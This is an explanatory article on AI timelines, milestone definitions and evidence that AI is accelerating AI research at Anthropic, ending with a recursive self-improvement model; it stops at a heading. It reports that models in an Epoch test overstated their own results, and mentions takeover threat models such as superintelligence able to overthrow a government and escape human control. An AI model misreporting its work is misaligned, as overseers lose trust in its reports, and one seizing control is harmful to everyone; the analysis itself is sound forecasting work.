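# Fast AI progress now and superintelligence later: how to weigh a near and a far horizon

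## What AI timelines measure and which milestones they date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence on the world. People have made such forecasts for decades. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The forecasts matter mostly for planning, because a safety measure that takes ten years to build is of little use if the danger arrives in two years.

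In late November 2026, two researchers compared their AI timelines in a discussion hosted by the podcaster Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, of Google DeepMind, had a median date of 2040 for "full automation". Yet according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, both thought the situation urgent enough to demand a serious plan. These forecasts raise the question of how far the speed of AI progress over the next few years bears on whether superintelligence comes soon or in twenty years. They also raise the question of how people should act while both dates remain credible. Answering either question clearly requires knowing which milestone each date refers to.

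### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar milestone and the vaguest. It roughly means AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds, but definitions vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the standard at the median human on most cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher one. It requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a piece in *Nature* early in 2026 argued that existing AI already qualifies. People who agree about what a particular machine can do may therefore still disagree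 about whether AGI has already arrived or is due in 2050, the median answer from the institute's experts.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside it, but once inside, they can't say exactly when they entered. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term and instead forecasts dates for narrower milestones.

The lowest of these is the Automated Coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Research also takes judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, which they call research taste. They therefore define a higher milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), as an AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over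 the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Neither milestone requires any ability outside building AI, so a superhuman AI researcher might be very bad at running a hospital ward.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) means AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

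Superintelligence means ability well beyond that of the best humans. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That definition depends heavily on the word "greatly", which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to quantify by requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median chemist scored 20 on some scale of chemical skill and the best chemist scored 30, a superintelligence would need to score 50. No one has a scale that covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project calls its own conversion from AI research skill into general ability very rough.

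People blur these milestones in everyday argument. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a forecast about TED-AI as a prediction of superintelligence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post discussed below, extends the word to AI that can merely take over AI research. Forecasts for the milestones differ. In November 2026, all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' update thought SAR likely to arrive during 2027, but they gave only a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year. Superintelligence in the strict sense is a more advanced milestone than TED-AI.

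Transformative AI differs from all of these because its definition starts from its effects. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, which was based on the amount of computing needed to train something like a human brain, defined it as AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ord defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its aims diverged from ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition combines a capability with an effect, and AI could be able to take over the world some time before it doubles the rate of progress.

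### Capability, effect and the point of no return

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks anyone who offers a date "Time until what?" and lists six possible answers, from the development of a system with given abilities to the death of everyone. Three kinds of date are enough for most purposes.

A capability date is when some AI system can do a thing, perhaps inside one company and unknown to the public. An effect date is when the world changes as a result. The two dates can be far apart. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a leading proponent of the view that AI is a "normal technology", takes the automation of AI research seriously, but he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Effect dates often concern economic growth. *Summary of Epoch's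 AI timelines podcast* describes a discussion at the research group Epoch AI in which Erdil put the median date for US growth above 5% a year at about 2055–2060, while Matthew Barnett, the more bullish of the two, said 2035–2040. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work, as Forethought reports it, was 2045. Both of Erdil's dates are older than the conversation with Kokotajlo, and he may not have given them at the same time. Still, quoting only his growth date would make his forecast seem a decade or more slower than quoting only his remote work date.

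Wording can move a date even further. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that outperforms people at every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap probably doesn't reflect what respondents believe. Perhaps they read "occupations" and pictured jobs actually disappearing, which is an effect of the capability. Either way, the medians depend on how respondents understood the questions.

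The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things turn out, and it need not coincide with anything visible. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave it about a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, came close to dating it in a November 2026 interview, when he gave a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Strictly, this is a capability date, because an AI that could overthrow a government has not yet done so. But the summary of the argument in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) includes the claim that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of controlling it. On that view, the point of no return could pass while growth statistics look ordinary.

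Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 are compatible because they date different milestones. Kokotajlo was dating a capability, superintelligence, while Erdil was dating full automation. Full automation can include factories and building sites as well as offices, in which case it also depends on robots and on people willing to install them. Superintelligence could therefore exist in a data centre in 2027 even if full automation took until 2040. Their disagreement is clearer when both forecast the same event. Patel's example is AI improving AI until it is more competent than any human expert, before 2029. Kokotajlo gave that more than 50%, and Erdil gave it around 20%.

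Forecasters can disagree widely even when they answer the same question. *AI Timelines* reports 2023 estimates from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

### A date is a summary of a distribution

A timeline in the full sense is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% among the years in which the milestone might arrive, leaving some for the possibility that it never does. Here is an invented example for TED-AI.

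| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
| 2032–2036 | 19% | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 12% | 82% |
| 2047–2056 | 8% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. (The 19% for 2032–2036 covers five years, so it averages less than 4% a year.) The median is the date when the running total reaches 50%, here late in 2031. Other percentiles work the same way. The 10th is the end of 2027 and the 90th is the end of 2056. The period between them is the 80% interval, and the forecaster sees a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it.

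So this forecaster can name 2028 as the most likely year and still see a 75% chance that TED-AI will not have arrived by the end of it. Real distributions are often just as lopsided. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project placed the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true, but considered AI at least that capable more likely than not within ten years.

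Confusing the mode with the median has already led to misleading news stories. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set the scenario in *AI 2027* (2025) in what was then their modal year for AGI; their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median and reported a large delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the medians instead. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. This is a smaller delay than the newspapers got by counting from 2027.

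The survey date of 2050 for AGI needs a similar correction. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The year 2050 is the median date *if* that happens. To reach even odds outright, one needs 50 of those 80 percentage points, which is five-eighths of the way through the conditional distribution. The experts put its halfway mark at 2050 and its three-quarter mark at 2065, so the outright median falls somewhere between the two. (This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

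Most of the near dates also assume that no major disruption or deliberate slowdown delays development. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no major supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown chosen by governments or AI companies. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 assume development "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". These forecasts apply only if their assumptions hold. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so a reader who takes the 60% as the overall forecast overstates it by 15 percentage points.

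The condition also explains how Lifland and colleagues can forecast SAR for 2027 and urge a pause in the same post. They are describing a path they want the companies to leave. But if a pause does come and 2027 passes without SAR, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### Time horizons and takeoff

One of the main measures behind these forecasts is the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports for each model. It is the time a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In May 2026 METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, at 80% success. Nobody knows how to convert these hours into a date for a milestone. During early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo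 and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite length would be the right threshold. METR's term is easily confused with a forecaster's own horizon, which is the span of years within which the forecaster expects an outcome or thinks it worth planning for. The near horizon runs about one to five years ahead, and the far horizon about two decades.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and far stronger AI. It is a duration, whereas a timeline gives a date, and people can agree on one but not the other. Two forecasters might both expect SAR at the end of 2027, but one expects superintelligence six months later, in mid-2028, and the other twelve years later, at the end of 2039. Evidence that SAR is on schedule would not resolve their disagreement.

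Informed estimates of takeoff are about that wide. In simulations from the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff ranges from taking a few months to fizzling out until more computing power becomes available. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of getting there in under three. Tadepalli presses this point against the November 2026 forecasts, whose main new evidence concerned how fast AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly dispute the later step from SAR to TED-AI, because they expect progress there to wait on things like data from fields outside AI research. For them, faster research at the AI companies is evidence about the date of SAR, and only indirectly, if at all, about the date of superintelligence.

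## How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely heavily on evidence about how well this works. People who discuss that evidence often conflate three claims: that AI progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that AI itself is causing the acceleration.

Showing that AI progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that AI is causing the acceleration requires different evidence for each claim. Repeating one measurement over time is enough to show that progress is fast, for instance if the best model's score on some index rises by 10 points in a year. Showing acceleration requires comparing two periods on the same index, such as a rise of 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. Even then, the extra 10 points might come from more computing power, more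 staff or a lucky idea. To credit them to AI, someone has to estimate what the company would have achieved without it, because the year can't be repeated without AI.

According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a two-part threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress." Overall progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in its stock-market filing, warning only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

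### Fast progress on tasks that people can time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The headline time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

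A hypothetical model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate. On the same curve, its horizon at an 80% success rate is only a little over two hours, so a 50% horizon can't be compared with the three-hour 80% horizon that METR reported for the Mythos preview in May. These hours measure how long the tasks take a human expert, and the model itself may work far faster or far more slowly.

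*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest figures, published on 20 November. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

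A doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, which is extremely fast. But growth is accelerating only if the doubling time is shrinking, since a constant doubling time multiplies the time horizon by the same factor each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, or eightfold growth a year. The change from eightfold to tenfold is small, and METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks between the two plots. So these figures are strong evidence that AI progress is fast, but weak evidence that it is accelerating. They don't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a time horizon is the same whatever made the model better.

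The tasks also leave out much of researchers' daily work. METR (2026) points out that all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. If a model had a time horizon of three years, it would therefore be unclear whether it could take over someone's three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager or completely alone.

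### Twice the earlier rate at Anthropic

The main evidence for acceleration comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

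The central measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
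| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of earlier progress in one. The confidence interval comfortably excludes a constant rate, but it covers only statistical noise within one method of analysis. The second row is more worrying, because a ratio of 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. Such ratios are also sensitive to the baseline, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Models are also nearing the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure.

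METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparisons between companies misleading. The public evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. A third possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than the rest of the industry.

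Including unreleased models changes the result substantially. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that with these models included, progress fits a steeper slope better than a single jump, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Someone who looked only at public models, Mowshowitz observes, could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos, with progress before and after it at the old pace. The distinction matters because a steeper slope is more likely to continue than a single jump is to recur.

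The result surprised some of the people best placed to predict it, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists two other awkward facts that METR disclosed. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Also, a member of METR's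 team discussed a role with Anthropic and was offered a job, but declined it; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. The published version of its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both numbers come from Anthropic's data, so this is hardly independent confirmation of the 1.9, but it makes it less likely that METR got its answer from an odd choice of method. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic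 risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this a guess. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. Without AI, the rate would still be nearly 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks that other factors played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

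The reasons for the 80% are redacted, so outsiders can only test whether the number makes sense. Cotra, who saw only the public version, does this by working out what help researchers would need from AI for progress to double.

Models become more capable through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace while the overall rate of progress doubles, algorithms must account for all of the increase. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If they used to account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole doubling.

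Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally and that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √labour × √(experiment compute). If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain it grows over time. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly 10x today. Anthropic also ran informal Slack polls in which employees picked an emoji to estimate their own speed-up from the newest model, and the figure for October 2026 was 12x.

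The doubling, the 80% and the polls seem consistent with one another. Tadepalli published an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but later came to doubt the polls and the assumption about experiment compute.

#### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for *training* as an explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for *experiments*, which Tadepalli thinks is very likely. When AI helps researchers produce and code more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. In Greenblatt's model, experiment compute at twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before.

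Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to revise the share credited to AI. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" means the compute the company uses for research and development. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and the company responds by multiplying compute by K. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Labour contributes 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute contributes 45%. If the 80% that METR credits to AI actually includes both contributions, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

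This argument is about what Anthropic should have done, and the public doesn't know what it did. Anthropic could buy extra chips or divert them from training and serving customers. If each extra batch means spending or giving up more than the last, the best response to a sevenfold gain in labour is to increase compute by much less than seven times. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates compute. Including a figure for experiments over time could help clear this up by showing how far the company departed from the trend.

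AI can arguably take credit for the extra compute too. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then their contribution also counts as AI's, and METR's 80% could be right even if Tadepalli is right about the chips. The split between AI and compute still matters for what happens next. Chips are scarce and expensive, so an acceleration that needs ever more of them is harder to sustain, and easier for a government to restrict, than one that needs only better models. Tadepalli makes the point about restriction explicitly, and thinks the argument favours rules that limit research compute.

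#### What researchers say and what they would trade

The polls also leave unclear what "12x" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a precise measure called serial labour acceleration. A company has 4x serial labour acceleration if its current AI assistance is as valuable to it as having no AI but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The speed-up has to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt, writing about an earlier claim by Anthropic, thought even 4x very unlikely.

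Tadepalli works out what a speed-up of 7x, well below the figures in the polls, would imply. In Greenblatt's model, seven times the labour is equivalent to 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11 times, the compute. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or firing 98% of its researchers, to giving up its frontier models. The 98% figure fits a rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that a sevenfold speed-up equals a 49-fold increase in staff. Tadepalli suspects that few researchers at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

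OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3x, which in the model makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the real effect to be slightly larger.

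The 12x and 1.3x estimates differ partly because the two groups were asked different questions. The OpenAI researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, while the Anthropic polls appear to compare the newest model with no AI at all. If GPT-5.2 had made people twice as fast (an invented figure), the total speed-up over no AI would be 2.6x. The companies and their internal models differ too. These differences don't come close to explaining a ninefold gap, however, and the trade-off question has an advantage over the poll because it makes people think about all of their work at once. Someone who wrote a week's worth of code in one afternoon can honestly remember a 10x speed-up even if they spent the rest of the week working at the usual pace. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple invites big answers. People who report 12x might hesitate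 to claim they had become 1,100% more productive.

Other attempts to measure uplift have had the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". More code also requires more checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review held back the gains from AI agents at the 718 firms they studied. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and asked how much more value they created with AI, because measures of speed can mislead. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in minutes instead of days, but might never have built it without AI.

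METR has been sceptical of such surveys when they supported the opposite conclusion. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Those objections apply at least as strongly to emoji polls on Slack, which METR treats as very loose evidence.

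A randomised trial would best isolate the effect of AI. METR ran one in early 2025, and AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. The tools have since changed so much that the result is mostly of historical interest. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged its data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably biases the measured speed-up downwards, since the people who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up. Some of those who did take part ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long they spent on each task.

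### A different result at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI, though one would expect to see signs of one there if AI assistance were enough to double a leading company's rate of progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

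Tadepalli takes DeepMind's recent success as evidence that better internal models don't give OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage in research. DeepMind's newest models have largely caught up with those companies' public models, which would be hard to explain if the two had such an advantage. But Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, and a company can also catch up by copying ideas or spending more, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

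DeepMind's position soon became less clear. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may contradict the October report, or a lot may have changed in a few weeks, but both statements could also be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow unless something made up for it, so AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall rate stays level. A steady index is therefore good evidence against acceleration but much weaker evidence that AI isn't helping.

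### Well-specified tasks and open-ended research

Nearly all the measurements that show rapid or accelerating progress use tasks with clear answers. METR limits its headline result to "well-specified tasks" and calls the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics that mostly measure programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect.

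Reinforcement learning gives us good reason to expect this pattern. It trains a model by rewarding success, so it works best where a computer can check success automatically, such as by running tests on a program. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the reward may take a year to arrive, and even then people may disagree about whether the choice was good. Companies have therefore pushed hardest on the abilities that are also easiest to measure, and a measured acceleration may partly reflect this focus.

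For this reason, METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the results show a lag, and it is unclear how long it will last. Sayash Kapoor, one of the "normal technology" authors, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

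Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models can invent a training method, which is closer to the work that matters most. Epoch took a recent method that human researchers had invented and asked two models that had never seen it to come up with something as good, with a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results, so anyone who handed research over to them would need a person to check every claimed discovery.

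Epoch's result is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. Epoch tested models working alone, while METR's assessment covers people and models working together. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". Researchers who choose the directions and leave most of the coding and testing to AI could plausibly progress much faster than before, even if the same AI would invent very little on its own.

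The rate at which models are improving at the inventive part is much harder to estimate, because one test of one method shows only how well they did at a single point. Epoch also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores can't show whether they would have produced it without that exposure. A fair repeat would need a new discovery that no model has yet been exposed to.

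## Whether faster AI research leads quickly to superintelligence

If AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, that company will get its next few models sooner. But for superintelligence to arrive within a few years, the acceleration has to continue and its results have to reach far beyond AI research. The usual argument that this will happen assumes that AI will soon do all AI research, that better AI will then build still better AI at an increasing pace without waiting for more chips, and that an AI superhuman at AI research will soon be superhuman at everything else.

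*AI 2027* presents this argument as a story. Co-author Eli Lifland summarises the plot in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. AI takes over coding early in 2027, then improves itself until it becomes superintelligent about a year later. The story comes true on time only if all three premises hold. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole argument only a 34% chance.

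### Handing over the whole of AI research

How close AI is to doing all AI research depends on how full automation is defined. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% threshold arbitrary and warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

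The test for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) instead compares AI working alone with the best people working alone. Suppose a company employs the best people, who would make one unit of progress a year without AI. Its AI would make 1.1 units without them, and together they make three. The company has a SAR, but firing its staff would still cut its progress by 63%.

Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer, though spending measures how much they use the agents, not how much the agents help. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Lifland and colleagues cited in August, put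 Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. People often expect research taste to be the last research skill AI acquires.

Even a small share of work that AI can't yet do limits how much research can speed up. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. That last tenth may be hard to hand over. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project suspects that "epistemics and alignment" could hold AI back even in coding. If AI's technical skill improves faster than the reliability of its reports, people will have to keep checking its work. The models in Epoch AI's October test, for example, overstated their own results.

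Informed people who doubt that a SAR will arrive in 2027 may still expect a short wait. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a 2027 arrival at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if companies that made no effort to slow down had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

### A model of the feedback

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement on a roughly fixed stock of chips is called a software-only intelligence explosion. Better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last because researchers find the easy ones first. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

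Software quality here means the amount of useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. A high *r* means good ideas run out slowly. The model has three steps.

1. One more doubling of software quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
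2. AI does the research, so the supply of labour scales with software quality. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
3. Time is effort divided by labour. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. Here are the results when the first doubling takes four months.

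| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 8 years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months with people doing the research. At that pace, software would become about a thousand times as efficient in five years, after ten doublings. If *r* is 1.5, AI would make the same gain in less than a year and a half. If *r* is 0.8, AI would take more than five years, because people kept up the old pace by adding researchers and chips.

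The length of the first doubling matters too. If it takes one month instead of four, all the times in the table shrink to a quarter, and even at *r* = 0.8 the ten doublings take only about two years. Such a start is conceivable, since Forethought expects companies to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. So even with an *r* below 1, progress could be extremely fast for a couple of years, though it would be slowing down throughout.

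At *r* = 1.5, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months. That is impossible, so *r* must fall at some point as software approaches its limits. No one knows how many doublings would happen before then, or how many it would take to get from a SAR to superintelligence.

#### Estimates of *r*

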